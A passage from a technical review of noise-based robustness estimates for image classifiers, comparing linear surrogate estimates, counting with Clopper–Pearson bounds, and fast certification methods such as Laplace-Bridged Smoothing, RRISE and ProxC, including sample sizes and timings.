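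The bound for the averaged estimate has both faults, and it also assumes that ‖ε‖² is constant. Under that assumption, the bound is zero when the curvature is equal in all directions, because the largest and mean eigenvalues coincide. The second row of the table above has equal curvature in all directions, but 0.1‖ε‖² has a standard deviation of 1.4, more than that of the linear part, and the averaged estimate is off by 0.11. (That margin curves downwards, which the proposition does not cover, but the same argument with the signs reversed would also give a bound of zero.) Increasing the dimension does not fix this under Han and colleagues' scaling, because the linear part shrinks as fast as the fluctuations in the curved part.

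Even if both bounds were correct, they would not show that averaging is more accurate, because the method with the lower error bound can still have the larger error. For example, the margin 0.5 + 2ε₁ + ε₁² in 100 dimensions at σ = 1 has a largest eigenvalue of 1 and a mean eigenvalue of 0.01, so the bound for averaging is 1% lower than the bound for the single-point estimate. The exact robustness is 0.659. The single-point estimate is Φ(0.25) = 0.599, an error of 0.060, and the averaged estimate is Φ(0.75) = 0.773, an error of 0.114.

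Han and colleagues call the bounds pessimistic because in high dimensions εᵀAε tends to stay near the value set by the mean eigenvalue. I think this is a better argument for averaging than the bounds are. When the curved part is almost constant, averaging absorbs it into the offset, while the single-point estimate leaves it out. Whether the curved part is almost constant in real networks is an empirical question.

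### What happens on real networks

Han and colleagues tested the estimates on the test sets of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10,000 images each. They trained linear models and small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the two CIFAR datasets. They also fine-tuned Vision Transformers on the CIFAR datasets, but tested those on only 100 images because counting took so long. Test accuracies ranged from 76% for the ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 to 99% for the transformer on CIFAR-10. The second lowest was 84%, for the linear model on FashionMNIST.

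For each image and noise level, they took a count over 10,000 draws as the true value and measured each estimate's absolute and relative error against it. The averaged estimate used 500 draws. They plotted the errors over a range of noise levels. The levels they single out in the text, 0.05 and 0.1, are for other measurements.

The averaged estimate was the most accurate, followed closely by the single-point estimate, and softmax confidence was the least accurate. Replacing the normal distribution function with the closed-form shortcut did not change this order. All the errors shrank as the noise level fell.

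Han and colleagues say the single-point estimate "followed closely", which suggests that the large gap in the 100-dimensional example is not typical of their networks at their noise levels. Either the Laplacian is small for most images, or most images are too far from any boundary for a shift in the offset to matter.

The second possibility makes average errors hard to interpret. At low noise levels most images have a robustness near 1, so any method that returns values near 1 will have a low average error. Han and colleagues point this out for softmax confidence, which happened to be high for most images in one of their models and so was close to the true robustness at low noise without measuring it. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to the linear estimates. A more demanding test would use only images whose counted robustness is between, say, 0.2 and 0.9.

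The reference values also limit how small a difference the comparison can detect. A reference value based on 10,000 draws has a standard error of up to 0.005, so even a perfect estimate would differ from it by about 0.004 on average for images with values near 0.5, and by 0.0024 for images at 0.9. Over thousands of images, these chance differences affect all the estimates about equally, so the ranking is probably reliable, but the measured size of a very small error is not.

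Robustness values near 1 also complicate the earlier finding that the averaged estimate stays accurate up to higher noise levels when training penalises the length of the gradient. Han and colleagues used penalty weights of up to 0.01, the largest of which lowered the ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76% to 60%. If the explained share rises with the penalty at a fixed noise level, the penalty has made the margins more linear. If it doesn't, the improvement probably comes from more images having a robustness near 1.

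Han and colleagues also plotted how robustness was distributed within each class, and found that the averaged estimate and the count gave very similar distributions. Both showed that the CIFAR-10 model was more robust on frogs than on airplanes, and that the FashionMNIST network was much less robust on pullovers than on sandals. The averaged estimate therefore seems good enough for ranking classes. It could still be wrong for individual images, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the distributions similar.

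The experiments don't show whether the averaged estimate's advantage comes from averaging outputs, averaging gradients or both, because they don't include a hybrid estimate that combines averaged outputs with the clean-input gradient. On a quadratic margin, this hybrid would capture the entire gain, since all of it comes from the offset.

### Evidence from other groups

No one seems to have published an independent replication of these accuracy results. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (2025) cites 17 works when it introduces research on the probability that a prediction stays the same under random disturbance, but it does not cite Han and colleagues' paper there.

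The nearest independent evidence is about linearisation in general. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) added uniform random noise of various amplitudes to the inputs of trained networks, and used 100,000 draws to compare the distribution of the outputs with the one predicted by a linearised version of the network. The networks used leaky ReLUs, which let a small part of a negative signal through instead of blocking it. The linearised version's error seemed to fall as the number of layers grew, and the paper concludes that linearisation works best for deep networks. This is encouraging and somewhat unexpected, since more layers might be expected to add more kinks. But these networks produced numerical outputs instead of labels, and a linear model can match the bulk of an output distribution and still give a wrong estimate of how often a margin falls below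 zero.

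## How many noise draws the averaged estimate needs, and what they cost

The errors in the worked examples above would remain even with unlimited noise draws. Using a finite number N adds random error to both the weights w, an average of gradients, and the offset b, an average of margins. When the margin is nearly linear, a handful of gradients is enough to estimate the weights accurately, but the error in the offset shrinks slowly as N grows. The backward passes take most of the compute in each draw, and only the weights require them.

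### Computing the weights from gradients or from outputs

Stein's lemma gives two formulas for the same weights, one that averages gradients and one that averages outputs multiplied by the noise. With finitely many draws, they differ greatly in accuracy. For the linear margin g = w·ε, with zero offset, every gradient equals w, so averaging gradients gives the exact weights from a single draw.

The noise-weighted formula instead averages the vector (w·ε)ε/σ². Choose coordinates so that w points along the first axis. In that direction, the vector's component is ‖w‖ε₁²/σ², which has mean ‖w‖ and variance 2‖w‖². In each of the other d − 1 directions, the component is ‖w‖ε₁εₖ/σ², which has mean zero and variance ‖w‖². The variances add up to (d + 1)‖w‖², and averaging over N draws divides this by N. The typical error, as a fraction of the length of w, is therefore

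√( (d + 1) / N ).

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so an error of 10% takes about 307,000 draws.

An offset b makes this worse because each output contributes an extra bε/σ², which is pure noise. If the standardised margin b/(σ‖w‖) is 2, reaching an error of 10% takes about 1.5 million draws. Subtracting the clean margin from every output before multiplying by the noise avoids the extra error.

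*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* tests both formulas in an attack on smoothed classifiers. The attack searches for a small change to the input that lowers the average probability of the correct class, so it needs the gradient of that average. The version that differentiates the network worked well with 1 to 8 draws per step in training and up to 128 in testing, and more than 128 brought no substantial improvement. This version is slightly biased because it takes the logarithm of an average, whereas the noise-weighted version is unbiased and needs no gradients of the network. But the noise-weighted attack was "quite weak", and the paper suggests that its variance was too high.

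A rough calculation supports that explanation. The gradient of an averaged probability is at most 0.40/σ long, a length it reaches when the probability steps from 0 to 1 at x. Suppose the class probability averages 0.8 over the noise. With 128 draws on a CIFAR-10 image, the random error in the noise-weighted formula has a length of about 0.8 × √(3,072/128)/σ, or 3.9/σ. This is about ten times the length of the longest possible gradient, so the attack moves almost entirely at right angles to the true gradient. If the probability varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2, subtracting the average first would have cut the error to about 2.5 times the longest possible gradient.

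A robustness estimate may need more than the 128 draws with which the gradient-based attack succeeded. The robustness formula requires the length of the weight vector and an accurate offset, while an attack requires only a direction that lowers the score.

### Published sample sizes

Agarwal and colleagues prove how many draws are enough for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and for C-LIME, which fits a regression to outputs. If no gradient is longer than G, the average gradient comes within e of its true value with probability 1 − δ once

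N ≥ K (G/e)² ln(d/δ),

where K is a constant that they leave unspecified. The number of draws hardly depends on the image size. With δ = 0.05, going from 3,072 coordinates to the 150,528 of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels raises the bound by 35%.

The number of draws need not depend on the dimension at all. In any dimension, the average of N independent vectors, none longer than G, has a typical error of at most G/√N. Changing one draw moves the average by at most 2G/N, and McDiarmid's inequality then shows that 12(G/e)² draws are enough to keep the error within e with 95% confidence. An error of G/10 therefore requires at most 1,200 draws. But if the gradients largely cancel, w is much shorter than G, and an error of G/10 may be as large as w itself.

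The bound for C-LIME is far larger. It grows as d ln(d/δ) and also depends on the noise level and the Euclidean length of the input vector. For a CIFAR-10 image with a pixel vector of length 28, a noise level of 0.25, an allowed error of 0.1 in the weights and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 11 trillion times another unspecified constant. Much of this must come from the proof. A regression with an offset gives the same weights wherever the inputs are centred, so the length of the input vector should not matter. On a linear margin, the regression also recovers the weights exactly from 3,073 draws.

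In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both needed far fewer draws than their theory predicts. SmoothGrad converged faster of the two, and both converged faster at lower noise levels.

### Why few draws make the weight vector too long

On a curved margin the gradients vary from draw to draw, so their average also has a sampling error. In high dimensions most of this error is at right angles to w, simply because there are so many such directions. By Pythagoras, a sideways error always makes the vector longer. The average squared length of the estimated weight vector is

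‖w‖² + ( E‖∇g‖² − ‖w‖² ) / N.

Let r be ‖w‖²/E‖∇g‖², the ratio used earlier as a rough check on the fit. The estimated vector is too long by a factor of about √(1 + (1/r − 1)/N), which makes the standardised margin too small by the same factor and pulls the robustness estimate towards one half.

The table shows the typical estimate when unlimited draws would give 0.977 and the offset is exact. The last row uses the noise-weighted formula on a linear margin in 3,072 dimensions, after subtracting the offset.

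| How the weights are computed | 5 draws | 10 draws | 100 draws | 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, r = 0.9 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Gradients, r = 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Gradients, r = 0.1 | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.972 | 0.976 |
| Noise-weighted outputs | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.639 | 0.773 |

Five gradients are plenty if they mostly agree, but if they mostly cancel, averaging only five raises the estimated failure rate from 2.3% to 11.6%. Han and colleagues do not report r for their networks, though they could easily compute it from the gradients they already average.

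The excess length comes from multiplying each gradient's error by itself when squaring the average. Averaging the dot products of every pair of gradients from different draws corrects this. The errors on different draws are independent, so the result equals ‖w‖² on average for any N. For five gradients of equal length at right angles, it correctly gives zero. With few draws it can be negative, which indicates that the gradients have no clear common direction.

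The correction also makes the noise-weighted formula practical when there are two classes, because the robustness formula then uses only the length of w. On a linear margin in 3,072 dimensions with the offset subtracted, averaging the products over different draws gives the length to within about 10% from roughly 500 draws, while estimating the whole vector that accurately takes 307,000. Also for a linear margin, the standard deviation of the margins gives σ‖w‖ to within 10% from even fewer draws, about 50.

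With several classes, sampling error also affects the estimated correlations between margins. On a given draw, every margin's gradient includes the same gradient for class t, so the errors in different weight vectors are correlated. This biases the estimated correlations between margins towards the correlation of the errors. Using only products of gradients from different draws removes this bias from the dot products too.

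### The error in the offset

The offset is an average of N margins, so its variance is the variance of one margin divided by N. The variance of a margin under noise is at least σ²‖w‖², the part that the linear surrogate explains. Dividing by σ‖w‖ shows that the standardised margin, the number that goes into Φ, has a standard error of at least about

1/√N.

The standard error of the estimated standardised margin is 0.45 for 5 draws, 0.32 for 10 and 0.045 for 500. It does not depend on the dimension, the noise level or the network. For an image with a standardised margin of 1 and a robustness of 0.841, about a third of runs with five draws would estimate the robustness as below 0.710 or above 0.926, even if the margin is linear and the weights are exact.

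Averaging margins still uses each draw better than counting labels does, because a margin gives a noisy input's distance from the boundary as well as its side, while a label gives only the side. When hardly any noisy inputs cross the boundary, the count provides little information, but every margin still helps to estimate the average. A small error in the standardised margin z changes the estimate by φ(z) times that error, where φ is the standard normal density. With N draws, the averaged estimate therefore has a standard error of about φ(z)/√N, compared with √(p(1 − p)/N) for counting.

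| Robustness p | Standardised margin | Averaged, 500 draws | Counting, 500 draws | Counted draws that match one averaged draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 1.6 |
| 0.841 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 2.3 |
| 0.977 | 2 | 0.0024 | 0.0067 | 7.6 |
| 0.9987 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 | 69 |

These ratios assume a nearly linear margin, known weights and enough draws for the error in z to be small. The last condition fails with only five draws, because an estimate of z that is too low raises the estimated failure rate by much more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers it. A direct calculation of average squared error shows that five averaged draws are as accurate as about 9 counted draws at p = 0.5, 16 at 0.977 and 45 at 0.9987. The advantage per draw at 0.9987 is therefore 9 instead of 69.

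Sampling error in the offset also biases the estimate towards one half. On a linear margin with known weights, the average estimate over many runs of N draws each is Φ(z/√(1 + 1/N)). For z = 2 and N = 5, this is 0.966, while the true value is Φ(2) = 0.977.

### Paired draws

Replacing N independent draws with N/2 draws, each used as both ε and −ε, removes most of the offset's error when the margin is nearly linear. The linear part of the margin changes by w·ε on one noisy copy and by −w·ε on the other, so these changes cancel in the pair's average, and a single pair gives the exact offset if the margin is exactly linear.

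For the 100-dimensional margin 1 + ε₁ − 0.01‖ε‖² at σ = 1, where averaging worked so well, ten independent draws give the standardised margin a standard error of 0.32. Five pairs use the same number of network runs and reduce the error to 0.063. This typically puts the estimate within 0.03 of its limit instead of 0.13, and independent draws would need about 25 times as many runs to match that accuracy.

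Pairs are worse than independent draws if the curved part of a quadratic margin accounts for more of the margin's variance than the linear part. The curved part is the same at ε and −ε, so the second draw adds no information about it. For the margin 11 + ε₁ − 0.1‖ε‖², which has an explained share of 0.33, pairing raises the variance of the offset by a third.

A quadratic term has opposite gradients at ε and −ε, so the average gradient of a pair is exactly w on any quadratic margin. Pairs therefore remove the excess length of the weight vector on these margins, but they leave the offset uncertain.

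If the gradient at the clean input is already available, one can instead subtract ∇g(x)·ε from each noisy margin before averaging. This removes most of the linear part without pairing, and it does not bias the average because the subtracted term has mean zero. In the 100-dimensional example, ten draws then give a standard error of 0.045. The subtraction works less well when the clean gradient differs much from the average gradient. For 1 + ε³, for example, the clean gradient is zero, so the subtraction does nothing.

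Pairing each draw ε with −ε helps counting much less. With a flat boundary and a robustness above one half, ε and −ε can never both change the label, which lowers the variance of the count by 11% at p = 0.9 and by about 2% at p = 0.977. The averaged estimate gains the most from these methods, so a fair comparison should let it use one of them. Han and colleagues do not mention either.

### Are five draws enough?

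Han and colleagues report that the averaged estimate converges after about 5 to 10 draws, while counting takes about 10,000. They don't define convergence or give a tolerance for either method in the text. For images near a boundary, the two numbers cannot reflect the same tolerance, because at p = 0.5 the standard error is 0.005 for a count with 10,000 draws and about 0.16 for the averaged estimate with five.

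To match the precision of a 10,000-draw count on a nearly linear margin with known weights, the averaged estimate would need about 6,400 independent draws at p = 0.5, 1,300 at 0.977 and 146 at 0.9987. The number falls to about six only at a standardised margin near 4, where the failure rate is 3 in 100,000 and both methods will nearly always report 1.00.

The result would be easier to explain if most images were far from every boundary. Suppose four in five images are so robust that any estimate gives 1, and the rest have a standardised margin of 1. With five draws, the average absolute error is 0.084 for the less robust images but 0.017 over the whole set. A curve of average error against the number of draws would look nearly flat from the start. Han and colleagues plot the distribution of robustness at several noise levels, but they do not give the share of images with robustness near 1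 or the error at five draws for the others.

A mean over many images can also settle after only a few draws per image, because the chance errors cancel. Five draws per image may therefore be enough to compare the average robustness of frogs and airplanes, apart from the bias towards one half. Identifying the individual images that noise is most likely to affect takes far more draws. Han and colleagues use the averaged estimate for both purposes.

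They used 500 draws for their accuracy results, rather than five, and say the estimate has converged at that number. With 500 draws, the sampling error is at most about 0.018 on a nearly linear margin, so those results are informative about the averaged estimate. They do not show that an estimate from five draws is equally accurate.

### What the published timings show

Han and colleagues timed each method on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet18 at a noise level of 0.1. They ran the noisy copies one at a time and in batches, on a CPU and on a GPU. The longest run of the averaged estimate used 100 draws, so the row for 500 draws is an extrapolation from that run.

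| Estimate | Draws | CPU, one at a time | CPU, batched | GPU, one at a time | GPU, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 100 | 59 s | 42 s | 12 s | 1 s |
| Counting | 1,000 | 9.8 min | 7.4 min | 2 min | 4 s |
| Counting | 10,000 | 101 min | 75 min | 20 min | 35 s |
| Single-point | none | 8 s | 7 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| Averaged | 5 | 41 s | 31 s | 6 s | 2 s |
| Averaged | 100 | 14 min | 12 min | 1.7 min | 6 s |
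| Averaged (extrapolated) | 500 | 70 min | 58 min | 8.5 min | about 22 s |

They report in the main text that the averaged estimate is 17 times faster than counting. Like the 35-fold speed-up of the single-point estimate, this figure matches the batched GPU column, where 10,000 counted draws took 35 seconds and five averaged draws took 2 seconds. The table in the main text shows only the runs that processed noisy copies one at a time, which would make the averaged estimate about 150 times faster on the CPU and 200 times faster on the GPU. The 17-fold figure is the fairer one, since anyone using a GPU for speed would process images in batches.

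These speed-ups all compare counting over 10,000 draws with averaging over five. At the 500 draws used for the accuracy results, the averaged estimate would be only 1.3 to 2.3 times faster than counting, depending on the column. On the CPU, it would take about 70 minutes, compared with 101 for counting.

When the copies ran one at a time, five averaged draws took as long as about 50 counted draws on the GPU and 70 on the CPU. When the copies ran in batches on the GPU, five averaged draws took as long as a few hundred counted draws. That last figure is rough because the times were rounded to whole seconds, and part of it is due to a fixed start-up time.

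### Backward passes and memory

Each averaged draw needs a separate backward pass for every class, as many as an entire single-point estimate. With ten classes, and a backward pass that takes twice the compute of a forward pass, one averaged draw takes as much compute as 21 counted draws, which need only one forward pass each.

The measured ratio is about 14 on the CPU and about 9 to 10 on the GPU with copies run one at a time. A likely reason is that the robustness estimate needs slopes only for the network's inputs, while a backward pass in training also computes slopes for its parameters. Each set of slopes takes about as much work as a forward pass, so ten input-only backward passes and one forward pass take about as much work as 11 forward passes, which is close to the measured figures.

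The compute needed grows with the number of classes. For a thousand classes, one averaged draw takes as much compute as 1,000 to 2,000 counted draws, and five averaged draws take as much as 5,000 to 10,000. Even the smallest version therefore takes about as much compute as the count it is supposed to replace. As with the single-point estimate, one can leave out most of the classes, here the ones that rarely come close to having the highest score on the noisy inputs.

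Memory also limits speed. A backward pass needs every layer's intermediate values from the forward pass, so the computer has to store them. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* lists avoiding this storage as an advantage of the gradient-free formula. Counting can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them, so a graphics card can handle larger batches of draws when counting than when averaging gradients.

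Averaging gradients also takes more memory than counting predictions, which requires only one number per class. A program can add each new gradient to a running total, so memory use does not grow with N, but it does grow with the number of classes and pixels. The totals take about 0.1 megabytes per image for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 600 megabytes per image for a thousand classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels.

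### Comparing the methods at equal cost

For a fixed amount of computing time, Han and colleagues' timings favour counting over a wide range of p. Five averaged draws take as long as counting 50 to 70 noisy copies, but on a nearly linear margin they are only about as accurate as 9 counted copies at p = 0.5 and 45 at p = 0.9987. Counting would therefore have the smaller average error at these levels, with no error from the linear surrogate. However, it would be of little use for ranking very robust images, because with 60 draws an image with a robustness of 0.9987 scores exactly 1 in 92% of runs, and so do many images that are more robust.

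With more draws, averaging does better at high robustness. Averaging 500 draws takes as much CPU time as counting about 6,900, or about 14 counted draws for each averaged one. For the same CPU time, counting is more precise unless the robustness is above about 0.99.

This comparison puts the averaged estimate at a disadvantage because it assumes a full set of backward passes on every draw. The offset usually needs many draws but only forward passes. The weights need backward passes, but only on a few draws if the gradients mostly agree. One could therefore compute 500 noisy margins and take gradients on ten of those copies. At the published CPU rates, this would take about 6 minutes for the 50 images instead of 70, which is the time needed for about 620 counted draws. On a nearly linear margin, it would match the precision of about 790 counted draws at p = 0.5 and 3,800 at p = 0.977, before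 any saving from pairs. The 500 noisy copies would also provide a count without extra passes, and a large gap between the count and the formula would show that the surrogate fits badly.

No published experiment compares the methods in this way. Such an experiment would have to give every method the same time per image on the same hardware, with batches as large as memory allows, and include the variants that need less computation as well as the original averaged estimate. Repeating each estimate with fresh noise would separate the sampling error from the error that extra draws cannot remove. The reference counts should use at least 100,000 draws, which keeps their standard error below 0.002. The experiment should report results by robustness band, so that the many images with robustness near 1 do not hide the errors on the rest. A test with 100 or 1,000 classes would be especially informative,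 because each added class increases the computation needed for an averaged draw but barely changes it for a counted draw.

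## Whether an estimate can stand in for a guarantee

More noise draws bring the averaged estimate closer to the robustness of the best-fitting linear model, which may differ from that of the network. On the 100-dimensional saddle margin, for example, the estimate tends to 1 as the draws increase, although noise changes the label about 8% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses a count of the noisy samples that keep the label, holds for any network and any number of draws. Finding the size or direction of a linear surrogate's bias requires such a count.

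Putting a linear estimate into the certified-radius formula makes the problem worse. With two classes, applying σΦ⁻¹ to the averaged estimate gives b/‖w‖, the distance to the surrogate's boundary. On the saddle that distance is unbounded, while the true vote share of 0.922 supports a radius of 1.42σ.

Han and colleagues stress that their method estimates robustness and does not give a guaranteed bound. They recommend it for understanding and debugging models, and adversarial robustness for security. They also acknowledge that the averaged estimate generally keeps some error even with unlimited draws. That error can be acceptable in debugging. Someone looking for fragile images can use the estimate to pick candidates and then check each one with 100 noisy copies, so a false alarm does little harm. A fragile image with a high estimate is a more serious problem because it won't be picked for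 checking.

Ranking images also requires less accuracy than measuring their robustness, since a bias that is the same for every image leaves the order unchanged. But the estimate can still misrank images because its bias depends on curvature, which varies from image to image. It would rank an image with the saddle margin above one with a linear margin and a robustness of 0.977, although noise changes the saddle image's label more than three times as often.

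### What the two case studies validate

Han and colleagues support the debugging use with two case studies. In one, described earlier, a small network distinguished high-scoring from low-scoring images far more accurately when the scores were averaged estimates than when they were softmax confidences. They conclude that estimated robustness identifies images vulnerable to noise better than softmax confidence does.

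The test does not quite show that, because its labels came from the scores themselves and not from counts of noisy predictions. A score that measured only brightness would also do very well, since a network can easily learn to recognise bright images, whether or not noise changes their predicted labels. Counting noisy predictions would settle the question. The CIFAR-10 test used 500 images, and classifying 100 noisy copies of each would take about 4 seconds at Han and colleagues' batched GPU speed.

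Han and colleagues compare the low-scoring images to support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary in an older kind of classifier, and suggest that the high-scoring images are typical of their class. The comparison with support vectors is loose, because the low-scoring images are test images and weren't used in training.

The other case study compares classes. It is better evidence because Han and colleagues checked the estimates against counts, which showed the same gaps between classes. This supports using the estimate to compare classes on those networks. On another network, the margins might curve downwards more around one class than another, and a linear estimate could then hide a real gap or show a false one.

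Counting also takes the least computation for class averages, because ten noisy copies per image are enough. For 10,000 test images, that takes 100,000 forward passes, as many as Cohen and colleagues use to certify a single image.

### A confidence interval around an approximation

Some recent methods go further than Han and colleagues and offer certificates with few or no noisy copies at the time of use. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, start from a linear approximation much like the single-point estimate. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, has five steps:

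1. Run the network once on the clean input and record its features, which are the outputs of the layer before the last.
2. Compute the slopes of the features at the clean input, and treat the features as linear in the noise.
3. Combine this with an estimate of how uncertain the last layer's weights are, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the logits.
4. Replace that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of class probabilities that add up to 1.
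5. Draw up to 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius from the count.

Sampling a Dirichlet distribution is very fast because it does not involve the network. On a data-centre graphics card, the method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for counting. On small devices the gain was larger:

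| Device | Network | Counting, 100,000 draws | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267 |

Lin and colleagues call the resulting bound statistically valid. It is valid for the Dirichlet distribution, because the samples come from that distribution. More samples narrow the interval around the Dirichlet distribution's value, however far that value is from the network's.

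Two approximations separate the Dirichlet from the network, and Lin and colleagues' validity theorem covers one of them, the replacement of the normal distribution with the Dirichlet in step 4. The theorem limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the class probabilities from the normal logits and those from the Dirichlet. The limit shrinks as the variance of the logits shrinks, but it contains a constant that the procedure never computes or subtracts from the bound. The proof also assumes a Dirichlet that matches both the means and the covariances of the class probabilities, which is generally impossible with three or more classes because fixing a Dirichlet's means leaves only one number to adjust.

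The linear approximation in step 2 has no error bound. The proposition that describes it is only that the logits are approximately normal, so the theory doesn't link the reported bound to the true probability that a noisy input keeps its label.

The certificate can fail even when the network is exactly linear. In the two-class model with a margin of 2 (logits of 1 and −1), a weight vector of length 4, a noise level of 0.25 and no uncertainty in the weights, the true robustness is 0.977. Lin and colleagues' formula gives a Dirichlet with parameters 8.39 and 1.14, which puts the predicted class ahead with probability 0.996. With 100,000 samples, the procedure would certify a radius of about 0.65, although the boundary is only 0.5 away. The Dirichlet matches the peak of the normal distribution and its curvature there, but its tail on the side of the boundary is too thin.

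Lin and colleagues' results suggest much larger errors on real networks. They tested a network trained without noise on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.5, and measured the share of images with a correct label and a lower bound above one half. Counting certified 8.4% of images and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified 85.4%, which they present as an improvement. However, a bound from 100,000 draws lies within about 0.005 of the true vote share, so counting would have certified nearly every image whose correct label won a majority. If both methods used the same network, as the set-up implies, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing wrongly reported a majority for the correct label on about 77% of the test images.

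Training with noise raised the share of images that counting certified from 8.4% to 63.4%, as one would expect if it makes the network more robust to noise. The share that Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified fell slightly. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to less concentrated logits, which make their approximation less accurate. The fall would also make sense if the method mostly measured accuracy on clean images, which training with noise tends to lower.

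The speed-ups also depend on using 100,000 draws as the baseline. The method takes 1.4 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, and the same device could classify about 200 noisy copies in that time. If all 200 kept the label, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be 0.966, which is enough for a valid radius of 1.8σ.

### Predicting the vote shares and calibrating the predictions

In *RRISE*, Park and colleagues also avoid noisy copies at the time of use, but they compare their surrogate with real counts before relying on it. The surrogate is a second neural network that learns to predict the vote shares from the clean image. To create its training data, they count the labels of 10,000 noisy copies of every training image. It starts as a copy of the original network, and training changes only its last layer.

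The network's predictions may still be too high, so Park and colleagues calibrate them on held-out images. For each image, they take the network's estimate of the predicted label's vote share and subtract a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the actual share. The difference is how much the network may have overstated the share. With 999 images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, for example, they would sort the differences and subtract the 950th smallest from all later predictions as a safety offset. If a new image comes from the same source, its difference is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the offset covers it with a probability of at least 95%. This is conformal calibration, and the 95% coverage holds however bad the predictor is. The Clopper–Pearson bounds add their own small failure rate.

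If the corrected share is above one half, it gives a radius in the usual way, and the second network's label agrees with the smoothed classifier's label at the same confidence level.

A bad predictor certifies fewer images, but its certificates remain valid. Park and colleagues applied the same calibration to an earlier surrogate by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024), which learns from the same counts with a different training objective. On CIFAR-100, the earlier surrogate certified 17.8% of images with the correct label, compared with 33.9% for the network in *RRISE*.

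Counting with 10,000 draws certified 34.8% on the same dataset. That gap of 0.84 percentage points was the largest among the four datasets. The gaps were 0.19 points on FashionMNIST, 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes). All these results allow a failure rate of 25% for both methods. A stricter rate requires a larger offset, which shrinks the radii.

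The results are also for a radius of zero, where a certificate requires only that the top label's share exceed one half. Counting needs few draws to test this. On CIFAR-10, it certified 70.98% of images with 500 draws and 70.88% with 10,000. Matching a 10,000-draw count at radius zero is therefore weak evidence of how well the second network would do at large radii, where small errors in a share near 1 matter most.

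Nearly all the computation in training goes to the 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. Counting also takes 10,000 copies for each new image, so the second network saves computation overall only after about as many new images as there were training images. Park and colleagues put that point at 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 60,000 for FashionMNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet. If counting used only 500 copies per image on CIFAR-10, the same network would need about a million new images to reach that point. Training the network on 500-copy counts as well would bring the number back to about 50,000.

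The break-even point comes later when the counting method stops early. Park and colleagues put it at 180,000 to 210,000 images in their text, and their detailed results range from about 165,000 to 425,000. Those figures do not follow from their formula, which divides the computation used for training by the computation saved per image. With the average numbers of draws they report, the formula gives 67,000 to 180,000 images.

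One could calibrate the single-point or averaged estimate in the same way, without a second neural network, by comparing it with counts on held-out images and subtracting an offset. Counting 10,000 draws for each of 500 CIFAR-10 images would take about six minutes at Han and colleagues' batched GPU speed. The result would be a valid lower bound for a stated share of new images, but the offset could be large if the surrogate badly overstates robustness on a few per cent of images.

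### One noisy copy and a threshold

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a simple test called ProxC. ProxC adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the input if the predicted class's score is above a threshold.

To choose the threshold, they run a full certificate with 2,000 draws on each of 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images. Only images that fail to get a certificate can be falsely approved, so they pick the lowest threshold at which the test approves such images rarely enough. This guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved despite having a label that an attacker has changed.

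ProxC's guarantee covers inputs that an attacker has already moved by up to a distance r, which the guarantee in *RRISE* does not. Conformal calibration assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration images, but an attacker can choose an input for which the second network's prediction is far too high. ProxC needs this assumption only for the unaltered inputs. Because the test adds Gaussian noise, moving an input by r can raise the chance of approval only by a limited amount. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow for that amount in advance by calibrating to a rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) instead of 5%.

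The table gives this stricter rate, which follows from the formula, and their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a noise level of 0.5.

| Radius r | Rate used in calibration | Full certificate approves | ProxC approves | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
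| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | none | none |

The calibration formula counts one extra false approval as a precaution, so with 500 images the measured rate can never go below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. This is why ProxC approves nothing at a radius of 0.75, where it would need about 1,200 calibration images. A version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image approved 39% of images at that radius for a vision transformer, compared with 60% for the full certificate.

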